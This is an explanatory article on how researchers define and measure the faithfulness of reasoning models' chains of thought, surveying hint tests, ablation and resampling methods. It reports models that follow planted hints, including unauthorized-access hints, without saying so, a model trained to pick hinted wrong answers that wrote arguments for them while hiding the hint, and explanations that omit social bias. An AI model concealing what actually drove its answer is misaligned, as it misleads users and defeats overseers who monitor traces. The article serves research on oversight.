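# What "faithful" means for long reasoning traces: four definitions compared

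## What is a long reasoning trace, and what would make it faithful?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it answers. Researchers call this working a reasoning trace, a chain of thought or a thinking draft. Developers usually make reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens the ways of working that lead to correct answers. OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek's R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet were early examples.

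A reasoning trace looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, and people use it as one. In 2025, Anthropic described how safety researchers search traces for things a model leaves out of its answer, hoping to spot deception. This only works if the trace is faithful, meaning that its content matches how the model actually reached the answer. Researchers broadly accept this general definition but make it precise in four different ways, so the same trace can be faithful under one definition but not another.

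### What the model writes, and in what order

Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, use a compact notation for the whole output. Given a prompt x, a model M produces

M(x) = (T, G, y), with T = (t₁, t₂, …, t_K).

The trace T consists of K steps. After the trace, the model may write an explanation G for the user. G and the answer y together make up the answer stage. G often resembles a short worked solution, so a reader can easily mistake it for the trace.

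Faithfulness research began with shorter texts. In chain-of-thought prompting, a user asks an ordinary language model to reason step by step, and the model typically produces one forward run of steps that ends in an answer. A reasoning model also backtracks, comments on its own work and tries alternative approaches before it settles on an answer. Xiong and colleagues attribute this behavior to reinforcement learning, or to training on the outputs of models that went through it. Because the model tries alternatives, its trace can contain two or three candidate answers that contradict each other. In a faithfulness test, a false step counts against a short forward explanation, but in a long trace it may be an accurate record of a mistake that the model made and later fixed.

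Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured the length and make-up of such traces in *Thought Anchors*. They collected one correct and one incorrect response from a 14-billion-parameter open model in the R1 family for each of ten competition-style mathematics problems that the model solves between 25% and 75% of the time. The 20 responses averaged 144.2 sentences and 4,208 tokens (words or fragments of words). Another language model, GPT-4o, labelled each sentence by its function. Calculation accounted for 32.7% of the sentences, recall of facts or formulas for 20.1%, and planning for 15.5%. Expressions of doubt, including backtracking, made up 14.0%, or about twenty sentences in an average trace. Statements of the final answer made up 0.7%.

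The sample is small. The model also often fails on these problems, so the share of doubt is probably higher than on routine questions. According to OpenAI's developer guide, its models' traces also vary in length, from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem.

### The 66666 problem

One of the ten problems asks how many bits the base-16 number 66666 has in binary. The answer is 19. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, but the first 6 becomes 0110, and its leading zero isn't counted. That digit therefore contributes three bits, and the other four digits contribute sixteen. Counting the leading zero would give 5 × 4 = 20.

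Bogdan and colleagues print the first 74 sentences of a correct response, numbered from 0. The model begins with the shortcut. It counts five digits, multiplies by four and gets 20. It asks whether that always holds and writes that it thinks so. In sentence 12 it writes that it should make sure, either by actually converting the number or at least by checking for a leading zero that might affect the count. In sentence 13 it opts for a conversion to decimal:

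6 × 65,536 + 6 × 4,096 + 6 × 256 + 6 × 16 + 6 = 419,430.

The decimal value, 419,430, lies between 2¹⁸ = 262,144 and 2¹⁹ = 524,288, so the number needs 19 bits. The model then writes that this conflicts with the earlier figure of 20 and that it must have made a mistake. It checks the decimal conversion for the error by repeating it term by term, gets 419,430 again, and rechecks the powers of two. It returns to the conflict only after these checks, suggesting in sentence 66 that "perhaps" leading zeros are not counted.

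Two sentences after the explanation, however, the model returns to 5 × 4 = 20. It compares 20 with 19 again, asks which is correct, and then proposes that the binary form has twenty places but starts with zeros that do not count. By the end of the printed passage the answer is settled in practice, since the model reached 19 whenever Bogdan and colleagues let it write the rest again from a later point.

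The change from 20 to 19 is a self-correction, a passage in which the model revises an earlier claim. It is unusually explicit because the old answer, the new answer, the conflict and a reason for it all appear in the text. The trace also contains a small abandoned branch. The model raises the leading-zero check in sentence 12 and drops it in sentence 13 without giving a reason, though that check was the shortest way to the right answer. The model returns to the idea more than fifty sentences later as the explanation, but would have left it out if it had stopped as soon as it reached 19.

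### Faithful and plausible

Most readers will probably find this trace convincing because it resembles a careful student's rough work, including the worry about the arithmetic. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) gave the standard warning against relying on that impression in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. An explanation can have either without the other. They give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the program's real reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this situation.

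Several rules for testing follow from the distinction. People should not rate explanations for faithfulness, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. A test should not reward explanations for leading to the right answer, because a faithful explanation of a wrong answer has to show how the model went wrong. A measured benefit to users is also poor evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is incorrect. Users would quickly learn to trust the outputs with highlighted words and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works.

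They also advise against trusting any method that people describe as interpretable by its nature. Their example was attention weights, the numbers that govern how strongly a model draws on each part of its input. Some researchers had treated these weights as ready-made explanations until later work cast doubt on this. The paper predates reasoning models, but the advice seems to fit them well, because a trace in fluent English also looks interpretable by its nature and is therefore easy to trust.

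Jacovi and Goldberg also argued that an explanation only approximates the process it describes, so it loses information, and anyone who looks for a mismatch will eventually find one. They called strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and asked for a graded notion instead, so that researchers could call a method faithful enough for a particular model and task, or for a particular kind of input. The same argument applies to long traces, because a few thousand tokens cannot record everything that happens inside a network with billions of parameters. Every trace would fail a standard that required a full record, so the interesting disagreement is over which omissions matter.

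### Two routes from question to answer

The explanations that Jacovi and Goldberg had in mind are mostly heat maps over the input, or texts that a separate component generates about a decision already made, too late to have caused it. A reasoning trace can cause the answer because the model generates the trace first and uses it while writing the answer. Each token the model generates depends on all the tokens before it, so the answer depends on the question as well as the trace.

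The question can influence the answer along two routes. In the first, the question leads to a written step, that step leads to another, and the last steps lead to the answer. In the 66666 problem, for example, the number 419,430 appears in the trace and the model then compares it with powers of two. The second route is through calculations inside the network that don't appear in the trace. A model that already knows the capital of France doesn't need to work it out, and if it writes a trace anyway, the answer may not depend on it. Both routes can be active on the same question. A model may half know an answer and half derive it, and its trace would look much the same whichever route it relied on.

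The answer may also fail to follow from the trace T if the model does new reasoning in its explanation G. Xiong and colleagues check for this by altering the conclusion of a trace, then comparing the answer the model gives after freely writing an explanation with the answer it gives when forced to respond at once. If the two differ, the trace alone did not determine the answer. The models they tested, all open, often added reasoning at this stage. They point out that this is not necessarily a defect, since a trace that ends on a wrong conclusion may contain a correct one earlier, which the added reasoning can recover. However, someone who monitors only the trace can miss the reasoning that determined the answer.

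An influence can also act through the trace without being mentioned in it. Suppose something in the prompt makes the model write a slanted argument, and that argument then produces the answer. Each step contributed to the answer, and a researcher who altered one might well see the answer change. But a reader would not find what slanted the argument anywhere in the trace. Cases like this are a large part of why one definition has not been enough.

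### The four definitions

- Completeness: a trace is faithful if it names the factors that caused the answer.
- Causal relevance: a trace is faithful if changing one of its steps changes the answer, or the chance of that answer.
- Counterfactual simulatability: a trace is faithful if an observer who has read it predicts the model's answers to altered questions better than an observer who has not.
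- Legibility: a trace is faithful if a given reader can follow what it says.

Legibility fits less well than the other definitions. Anthropic treats it as separate from faithfulness and says an ideal trace would be both understandable and faithful. That distinction is reasonable, because a perfectly readable trace can be entirely made up. Legibility still belongs in the comparison because a reader who cannot follow a trace gets little from it, however accurate it is.

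An invented variant of the 66666 problem shows that the first definition soon raises a question of degree. Suppose the prompt includes the line "A professor indicates that the answer is 20 bits." (The wording imitates one of the hints Anthropic planted in its tests, in which a Stanford professor indicates an answer.) As before, the model gets 20 by multiplication and 19 by conversion. It then writes that each digit takes four bits, that this matches the professor's answer, and that the answer is 20. Suppose also that the model reliably answers 19 when the line about the professor is missing.

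The note decided the answer, but the trace mentions it only as a second opinion supporting an arithmetical argument that would have led to 19 on its own. This is partial verbalization, meaning that the trace mentions the cause but not its full role or weight. A test that only checks whether the trace mentions the note would pass this trace, even though it would mislead a reader about why the model answered 20.

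### Who gets to read the trace

All four definitions assume that somebody has the trace, but outsiders do not have it for the best-known commercial models at the end of 2026. Anthropic's strongest restrictions are relatively recent. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking output, whereas the Claude 4 models return a summary.

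Anthropic has since gone further. According to *Thinking*, its developer guide as of November 2026, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Customers can request a summary written by a different model, but current models return an empty field by default. The full reasoning comes with the response only in encrypted form, though customers pay for all of its tokens. On several models, trying to get the internal reasoning into the answer may lead to a refusal.

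OpenAI had a similar policy that month, withholding raw reasoning tokens and returning summaries only to customers who asked for them. Google's June documentation, *Gemini thinking*, also describes summaries on request but no access to the full text. A later Japanese version, *Gemini の思考*, still describes summaries accompanied by an encrypted signature. xAI's *Model Capabilities* states that xAI encrypts the reasoning content of its Grok models.

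Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the exception. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to return the full trace from the company's open models, and notes that its hosted models will not offer this for now. The experiments by Bogdan et al. and Xiong et al. both used open models.

An outsider with only a summary can apply some of the definitions, but imperfectly. Researchers can measure how readable the summary is, or how well it helps people predict the model's other answers, but these are measurements of the summary rather than the original reasoning. Completeness is harder to judge because, if the summary omits a hint, an outsider can't tell whether the model never wrote about it or the summarizing model left it out. An outsider can't test causal relevance, which requires changing a step and watching what the model does next. Anthropic's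 interface does not allow this. When the thinking field comes back empty, the server rebuilds the original reasoning from the encrypted copy and, according to Anthropic, ignores any text that a customer has typed into the field.

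## Must the trace name every cause of the answer?

To test a trace for completeness, a researcher has to know at least one cause of the answer without relying on the trace. The simplest way is to plant one, like the professor's note in the invented 66666 variant, and see whether the model mentions it in the trace.

Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) distinguish completeness from soundness in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*. They divide a prompt into concepts, such as the age or gender of a job candidate, and record which ones the explanation credits with influencing the answer. The explanation is complete if it credits every concept that had a causal effect on the answer, and sound if every concept it credits had such an effect. For example, a trace is incomplete if it omits the professor's note when the note decided the answer, and unsound if it credits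 the professor when the note made no difference. The best-known test of reasoning traces checks only for incompleteness.

### The hint test

The test goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023), which used chain-of-thought prompting on ordinary language models. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues biased prompts, for instance with a positional pattern in the worked examples, and found that the models followed such cues without mentioning them. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) describes another task from the 2023 paper, in which the model chooses between two people on deliberately ambiguous evidence. Turpin and colleagues added small details about what each person was doing or saying, so that a model could cite a detail to justify a choice that came from a stereotype.

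The version that researchers now use on reasoning models has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, with a hint in the prompt that points to one of the options.
3. Keep the question only if the model first gave some other answer and now gives the hinted one.
4. Check the trace from the second run for a mention of the hint.

The score is a simple ratio:

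score = switches with a mention of the hint / all switches to the hinted answer.

Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 questions, the model switches its answer on 200 of them when given a hint, and 50 of those traces mention the hint. The score is 50/200, or 25%. It excludes the other 800 questions because nothing shows that the hint affected the model's answers to them.

The score depends heavily on the denominator. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) includes a score that counts every question and treats only an unmentioned switch as a failure. The invented example has 150 such failures in 1,000 questions, so the same traces would score 85%. If switches are rare, this kind of score stays close to 100% whatever the explanations contain.

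Some of the 200 switches may have nothing to do with the hint. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, and a model that wavers between options may land on the hinted one by luck. Its trace is then right not to mention the hint, but the test counts the omission as a failure. Luo and colleagues give a corrected formula, which they take from Chen, Benton and colleagues' *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025):

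corrected score = min{(1/α) × (switches with a mention / all switches), 1}.

The factor α can be thought of as the share of switches to the hinted option that the hint caused, so it shrinks as chance switches become more common. One way to estimate it is to count switches to other options, which the hint can't explain. On a four-option question, a model that abandons its first answer can move to the hinted option or to either of two others. If it moved to one of those two on 40 questions, chance should have sent it to the hinted option on about 20. That leaves 180 of the 200 switches attributable to the hint, so α is 0.9 and the corrected score is 25%/0.9, about 27.8%. The estimate is rough because a hint also draws answers away from the other two options, and the correction assumes that no trace from a chance switch mentions the hint.

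Researchers can also design the test to reduce chance switches. Luo and colleagues and Young both ran their hint tests at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness, although any extra sentence might still change a close decision. *CRoS* (2026) uses open-ended questions, where a model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer. It also keeps only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, and hints at a wrong answer.

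### From 25% to 90%

Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They added six kinds of hint to questions from MMLU, a broad set of exams, and GPQA, a graduate-level science test. Some hints were neutral, such as a professor's opinion or invented metadata that contained the answer. Others were statements that the model had gained unauthorized access to a system and could decide whether to use what it found there.

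Anthropic's team reported that, averaged over the hint types, Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and R1 did so in 39%. The traces that omitted the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. The models also seemed to mention hints less often on harder questions.

The team then tried to raise the score by training Claude on difficult mathematics and coding problems, on the theory that a model that relies more on its trace will include more in it. The score rose at first, by a relative 63% on MMLU and 41% on GPQA, but levelled off at 28% and 20%. In another experiment, they rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The model learned to do so in more than 99% of cases, but in most test settings it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Instead, it often wrote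 an argument for the wrong answer.

Anthropic acknowledges that these were contrived multiple-choice quizzes and that the questions didn't really require a trace. On a harder task, a model may be unable to use a piece of information without writing about it. If so, the low scores would be weak evidence about the traces that matter most for the answer. The scores also cover only the causes that researchers chose to plant. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) avoids planted hints and looks for inconsistencies on standard questions, such as a model arguing for the same answer to two questions when those answers contradict each other.

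The two headline figures are also less stable than they look. Young ran a similar test on twelve open-weight reasoning models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint, and collected 10,276 switches. Scores ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1, which had scored 39% in the earlier study, scored 74.8%. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, that the hosted model may have changed, and that the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment. Young also found no consistent relationship between trace length and score.

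Changing only the judge can change the score substantially. Young scored all the switches twice. The first method searched for telltale words and sent the unmatched traces to a panel of three language models. The second gave every case to Claude Sonnet 4 and asked whether the trace depended on the hint to reach its answer. The overall scores were 82.6% and 69.7%. For hints that cited a professor, they were 97.3% and 53.9%, probably because many traces mention the professor without giving the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer, and a word search can't distinguish a mention from a reason. Luo and colleagues' judge also requires a stated reason and rejects a trace that merely mentions the suggested option. The two small open models they tested scored 22.5% and 12.0%.

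Young's panel could also easily have missed acknowledgments near the end of long traces. It saw only 4,000 characters of each trace, or roughly a thousand tokens, while one model's median trace was 3,818 tokens long.

The result also depends on which part of the output the researcher reads. In a rougher keyword count, Young found the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but in only 28.6% of the answer stages. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the hint appeared in 93.0% of the traces and in none of the final answers. Anyone who sees only the answer stage, as customers of the large commercial models often do, would greatly underestimate how complete these models' traces are.

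### Which causes have to be in the trace?

When researchers plant a hint in the prompt, they know in advance which cause the trace should name. Without a planted hint, there are too many causes for any trace to name them all, because every phrase in the prompt can slightly shift the probabilities of the answers, and so can much of what the model learned in training. Any usable definition of completeness therefore needs a threshold for how important a cause must be before the trace has to name it.

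Under the formal definition in Luo and colleagues' paper, an uncredited concept is hidden if it has any effect above zero. To count hidden concepts, however, they use a stricter threshold. They put causal effects and rates of mention on a common scale for each question, and call a concept hidden if its effect exceeds its rate of mention by more than one standard deviation. By that rule, they find 12 hidden concepts for the open model Qwen3.5-27B in a sample of 100 questions about people from different social groups. A cutoff of half a standard deviation would presumably have given a larger number, and the definition provides no basis for choosing between the two cutoffs.

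The hint test also has a threshold, though it is easier to overlook. A hint counts as a cause only if the model's answer changes. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Probabilities Also Matter* that such a test can count a small effect and miss a much larger one. Raising an answer's probability from 49% to 51% counts because that answer becomes the most likely one, but raising it from 1% to 49% doesn't, even though the increase is twenty-four times as large.

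In *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist questioned the demand that a trace name every cause. A complex decision depends on a huge number of factors. A person explaining one is unaware of some of them and would need an enormous number of words to list the rest. Listeners know this and don't call an explanation false just because it leaves things out. The blogger asks why anyone should expect more of a language model, and adds that researchers use other methods of studying a network's workings even though those are also partial. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, likewise argue that an omission may make a trace incomplete without making it unfaithful.

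The argument succeeds against a demand for full disclosure, but hardly anyone demands that. People do expect a human explanation to include some causes. A doctor who recommends a drug needn't mention having read about it on a train, but patients would feel deceived if the doctor left out a payment from the manufacturer, even if the payment was only one influence among many. Whether listeners expect to hear about a factor depends on how much it mattered and whether they would have objected to it. A definition of completeness for traces probably needs both tests too, and only the first can be settled by measurement.

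The main worry about nostalgebraist's position is that the omitted causes may be the ones that matter most. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, warn that models might conceal the very influences people would disapprove of, such as demographic bias or an intention to deceive. In that case, tests on harmless everyday questions would overestimate how faithful the models are. In the essay, nostalgebraist expects unfaithful traces where training pushes against revealing the real reasoning. Anthropic's reward experiment suggests that traces may be unfaithful even when training doesn't directly discourage disclosure, since the reward, as Anthropic describes it, was for giving the hinted answer, not for staying silent about the hint.

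The evidence is mixed on whether models omit the worst causes most often. In Chen and colleagues' study, R1 mentioned hints about unauthorized access 19% of the time, below its average of 39%, while Claude mentioned them 41% of the time, above its average of 25%. Young's twelve models acknowledged hints about unauthorized access most often, at 79.4%. They least often acknowledged a hint that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation, at 35.5%. Young also cites work by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A general tendency to hide the most objectionable influences would not produce this pattern. Models may comment on a prompt about stolen answers more often than on an appeal to their own earlier choice simply because it is stranger.

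Some influences may be hard for any trace to report. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint creates a subtle bias that builds up over many sentences, mostly without being mentioned. The hint would then not decide the answer at any single point in the trace. A sentence such as "I chose this because of the hint" would summarize the accumulated effect, and no single step would have prompted the model to write it.

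### Measures that come in degrees

One response to the threshold problem is to do without a cutoff and ask whether explanations mention strong influences more often than weak ones. Siegel and colleagues built a measure on this idea in their 2024 paper. They insert a random adjective or adverb into a question and record how far the model's probabilities move, using the total variation distance:

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

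where P and Q are the model's probabilities for each possible answer x before and after the insertion. For a question with two possible answers, the move from 49% to 51% has a distance of 0.02 and the move from 1% to 49% a distance of 0.48. In one of their examples, the word "joyous" in a sentence about horses changed the model's verdict on whether the horses were scrawny, with a distance of 0.7, and the explanation cited the word. The score is the correlation, over many insertions, between the distance and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that a mention carries no information about influence.

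Siegel and colleagues had a second reason for using a correlation. An explanation can pass a plain mention test by repeating the entire prompt, which includes every influential word but doesn't show the reader which words mattered. They saw a mild form of this with Llama-2-70B, an older open model. Its explanations omitted the decisive word 24.1% of the time on ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, and 29.3% of the time on e-SNLI, where the model compares two sentences. The ECQA explanations therefore did better on the plain test, but their correlation was lower, at 0.083 compared with 0.411 on e-SNLI. They tended to be wordy and to repeat much of the question, so they mentioned the decisive words along with nearly everything else.

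This matters a lot for reasoning models, whose traces are long enough to restate the whole prompt several times. If a developer trained a model to score well on a plain mention test, the easiest strategy for it to learn would be to list every feature of the prompt in every trace.

The correlation has its own bias. When influential words are rare, it favors short explanations, as Siegel and colleagues showed in 2025. On one of their datasets, only 1.4% of the insertions changed the answer of a large open model. In an invented case, 14 of 1,000 insertions change the answer. A terse model mentions 7 of those 14 words and 49 of the other 986. A wordy model mentions 13 of the 14 and 472 of the others. Both models mention the words that mattered at a rate 45 percentage points higher than the words that didn't. A plain mention test gives the terse model 50% and the wordy model 93%, but the correlation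 between mention and changed answer ranks the terse model higher, at about 0.23 compared with 0.11.

Their remedy is to score explanations by how well they separate influential words from uninfluential ones. They ask a model for explanations at several levels of detail, from very concise to very comprehensive. For each level, they plot the share of influential words mentioned against the share of uninfluential words mentioned, and then take the area under the curve. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Because the measure covers the whole range of lengths, it doesn't favor a particular one. In a study of 75 models, larger and more capable models generally scored higher on this and the other measures. However, the explanations were short, and the questions were everyday ones that gave an accurate model little reason to leave out an influence. The method also needs a model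 that can change the detail of its explanation on request, which may be harder for a trace of several thousand tokens.

People rarely worry about single adjectives, so Matton and colleagues work with whole concepts. A second language model lists the concepts in a question and rewrites the question with one of them removed or changed. A concept's causal effect is the average shift in the model's answer probabilities when the concept changes. Its implied effect is the share of the model's explanations in which it appears as an influence on the answer. Faithfulness is the correlation between these two effects across all the concepts in a question.

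In one example, GPT-3.5 chose between a male and a female candidate for a nursing job and preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When Matton and colleagues swapped only the candidates' genders, so that the woman had the other candidate's age and qualities, it still preferred her 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited skills and age but never gender. In another example, GPT-4o had to say which of two volunteers at a bake sale, a rich man or a low-income man, was incompetent. The men's wealth had an effect of 0.64 on its answers and their actions had an effect of 0.03, but its explanations always credited the actions and never the wealth. The correlation for that question was −0.34.

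On 30 questions of this kind, GPT-3.5 scored highest, at 0.75, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0.62 and GPT-4o at 0.56. The uncertainty is large (the 90% interval for GPT-3.5 runs from 0.42 to 1.00). None of the three is a reasoning model. On 30 medical exam questions, the scores were lower, between 0.30 and 0.50.

A model can score well and still make the more harmful kind of omission. GPT-4o's explanations more often left out a safety behavior, in which the model declined to choose merely because information about social identity was present. GPT-3.5's more often left out social bias. Matton and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5, which had the best score, may therefore have been misleading in the more harmful way. The score is a correlation between mentions and influence, so a hidden prejudice affects it no more than any other hidden influence of the same size.

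Graded measures can also show an improvement where the hint test shows a decline. Luo and colleagues told two models to ignore any opinion that the user expressed about the answer. For Qwen3.5-9B, the share of switches in which the model acknowledged the hint fell from 22.5% to 1.9%, but the correlation between effect and mention rose from 0.27 to 0.48. Both measures moved in the same directions for Gemma-4-12B. The intervals around the correlations overlap, so the rise may be partly noise. A real rise would make sense, though, if the instruction weakened the hint's influence on most questions. The correlation improves when there is less hidden influence to report, whereas the hint test covers only the switches that remain, and the models acknowledged the hint in almost none of those.

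## Must each step make a difference to the answer?

A model can pass a hint test without using its trace to reach the answer. For example, it could mention the professor's note, write forty lines of arithmetic and then answer from memory. Researchers who define faithfulness as causal relevance test for this by changing part of the trace, but not the question, and checking whether the answer changes or becomes less likely. If neither happens, the altered step fails the test, even if it looks sensible.

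In this approach, the steps themselves are the candidate causes, so the researcher doesn't need to know a cause in advance. The researcher does have to decide what to replace a step with and how much the model may write afterwards. Measures often give different results for the same sentence, mostly because they differ in these two choices.

### Cutting, corrupting and replacing a trace

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced four tests that later researchers have adapted in many ways. The paper predates reasoning models. It used a 175-billion-parameter chat model, prompted to think step by step on eight multiple-choice tasks, and the traces averaged only four sentences. The four tests were:

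- Cut the trace after each sentence and ask for the answer at once.
- Have a second model write a mistake into one sentence, then let the first model write the rest again.
- Have a model reword the beginning of the trace, then let the first model continue.
- Replace the whole trace with filler text, a string of dots.

The first two tests look for post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes when its conclusion is already certain. One example question states that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. In the original trace, the model multiplies the two figures and gets 7.2%, which is one of the options. When 24% is replaced with 20%, the model gets 6%, which isn't an option, and chooses 4.67%, so it evidently used the altered sentence.

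The results depended heavily on the task. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the trace changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school-level science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time. The model already answered 96% of the easiest science questions correctly without a trace, so the trace could correct few of those answers. Inserting mistakes into the trace produced almost the same ranking of tasks.

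The other two tests reword the trace or replace it with filler dots. If a model hides useful information in its choice of words, rewording the trace should lower its accuracy. If it benefits only from the extra computation that a longer text allows, dots should work as well as sentences. Lanham and colleagues found that rewording made little difference and that dots didn't improve accuracy on any task. Zaman and Srivastava later turned the filler test into a yes-or-no measure. They replace the whole trace with three dots and count the trace as faithful if the answer changes.

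A trace can affect the answer without making it much more accurate. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, writing a trace raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, yet answers were more sensitive to cuts and mistakes in the trace than on any other task except AQuA. The model was using its reasoning, but the reasoning led to wrong answers about as often as to right ones. On most of the tasks studied, larger models' answers depended less on their traces, probably because these models could do more of the reasoning without writing it down.

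Cutting can also produce a score for a position in the trace. *LIFT* (2025) uses the formula

sᵢ = log p(a | q, r₁, …, rₙ) − log p(a | q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁),

where q is the question, a the answer and r₁ to rₙ the steps. The score measures how much the answer depends on step i and everything after it. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.9 after the full trace, 0.3 just before step 5 and 0.6 just after it. Then s₅ is log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.10 with natural logarithms, and s₆ is log(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41. The difference of 0.69 is the logarithm of 2, because step 5 doubled the probability. An advantage of cutting is that the model never has to read a sentence that somebody else has tampered with.

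### Forced answering and resampling

The difference between s₅ and s₆ treats a step's importance as the change in what the model would answer if it had to stop there. Bogdan and colleagues call a measure of this kind forced answer importance. They interrupt the model before and after a sentence, append the beginning of a final answer, and let the model complete it 100 times at each point. They then compare the two sets of answers using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

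D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)).

P and Q are the probability distributions over possible answers x with and without the sentence. The divergence is zero when they are identical and grows as they differ more. It doesn't show whether the sentence helped or hurt.

Their alternative is resampling. Instead of demanding an answer, they let the model write the rest of the trace again, 100 times from the point just before the sentence and 100 times from the point just after it. If the sentence matters, the two sets of continuations should end in different answers. In an invented case, the continuations written without the sentence end in 19 half the time and in 20 the other half, while those that include it end in 19 nine times out of ten. With the first distribution as P, the divergence is

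0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51.

But the model may write the same sentence again. Suppose 80 of the 100 fresh continuations begin by restating the original sentence, and 90% of those reach the right answer, while only 50% of the other 20 do. Overall, 82% are right, which is so close to the 90% with the original sentence in place that the sentence looks almost irrelevant. Bogdan and colleagues therefore convert sentences into numerical representations of their meaning and keep only the continuations whose first sentence differs enough from the original. They call the resulting measure counterfactual importance, which in this example compares 50% with 90%.

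The filter reduces the data available for the estimate, which becomes unreliable if fewer than about ten continuations begin differently, according to the paper. This affects calculations more than plans, because the preceding lines usually determine the next line of arithmetic. A low score for a calculation may therefore be based on only a few unusual continuations.

Forced answering and resampling rank the sentence types in nearly opposite ways. Calculations have the largest effect under forced answering, but under resampling, plans and expressions of doubt, including backtracking, have more effect than calculations or recalled facts. A second, smaller model in the R1 family showed the same pattern under resampling.

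A sentence's effect on the answer depends on whether the model must answer immediately after it or can keep reasoning. A plan such as "convert it to decimal" doesn't help a model that must answer immediately, because it contains no result, whereas a calculation supplies one. When the model can continue, the plan determines which calculations it does, and removing one of them changes little because the model will usually do it in the next sentence anyway.

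### Sentence 13

In sentence 13 of the 66666 trace, the model decides to convert to decimal. The share of resampled continuations that end in the correct answer, 19, falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rises sharply at sentence 13. Bogdan and colleagues point out that forced answering does not detect this change. This is probably because the model has only a plan at this stage, and 20 is still the only answer in the text.

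The next sentences work out 419,430 and then the number of bits. Forced answering should show a large change when the model reaches those results. Resampling should score most of these sentences low, since a model that has just decided to convert the number will nearly always do so. A reader can look to sentence 13 for why this attempt succeeded, but needs to examine the arithmetic to check the answer. The arithmetic may score close to zero under resampling even though an error in it could ruin the result.

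A plan can affect later sentences without affecting the answer much, so Bogdan and colleagues also measure links between sentences. In a problem about the digits on the pages of a book, a sentence stating a plan to count the 4's in the units place raised the probability of a later sentence, "Starting with the 4's", by 0.39.

They also look inside the model. In one method, they block later text from drawing on a chosen sentence and measure how much the model's predictions for each later sentence change. In the 66666 trace, blocking sentence 12, where the model first raises the leading-zero check, clearly changed the predictions for sentence 66, where leading zeros return as the explanation. The links found this way correlated positively with those found by resampling in 19 of the 20 traces, but the average rank correlation was only 0.20. Some disagreement is expected because blocking aims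 to isolate a sentence's direct effect on another, while resampling also includes effects that pass through the sentences in between.

### Steps that repeat each other

Long traces often contain the same result more than once. Suppose a model derives 19 by conversion, checks it and writes 19 again. If a researcher alters either statement, the model still answers 19 because it can use the other. Each statement then looks irrelevant, even though the model might not reach 19 if both were removed. Bogdan and colleagues say their analyses don't yet fully handle cases like this, where an answer has more than one sufficient cause.

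Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, try to deal with the problem by testing each step twice. They first alter the step while leaving all the earlier steps intact, which shows whether the step is necessary. They then alter the earlier steps as well and check whether the original step can still move the model toward its answer, which shows whether the step is sufficient. Let y* be the answer the model gives after its full trace, C the earlier steps, s the step in question, and C′ and s′ the altered versions. Then

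necessity N = P(y* | C, s) − P(y* | C, s′),

sufficiency S = P(y* | C′, s) − P(y* | C′, s′),

True-Thinking Score = ½(|N| + |S|).

To alter a step, they shift each number in it up or down by 1, 2 or 3, or delete the step if it contains no numbers. They measure P(y*) by prompting the model for its answer immediately after the step. Because the formula uses absolute values, a step that moves the model away from its eventual answer counts as much as one that moves it closer.

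In an invented example, the step being tested is the second statement of 19. With the earlier steps intact, the model's confidence in 19 is 0.98 when the statement is correct and 0.97 when it is changed to 17. With the earlier numbers altered too, confidence is 0.40 with the correct statement and 0.10 with the changed one. Necessity is 0.01 and sufficiency is 0.30, so the score is ½(0.01 + 0.30) = 0.155. Someone who measured only necessity would conclude that the step hardly matters.

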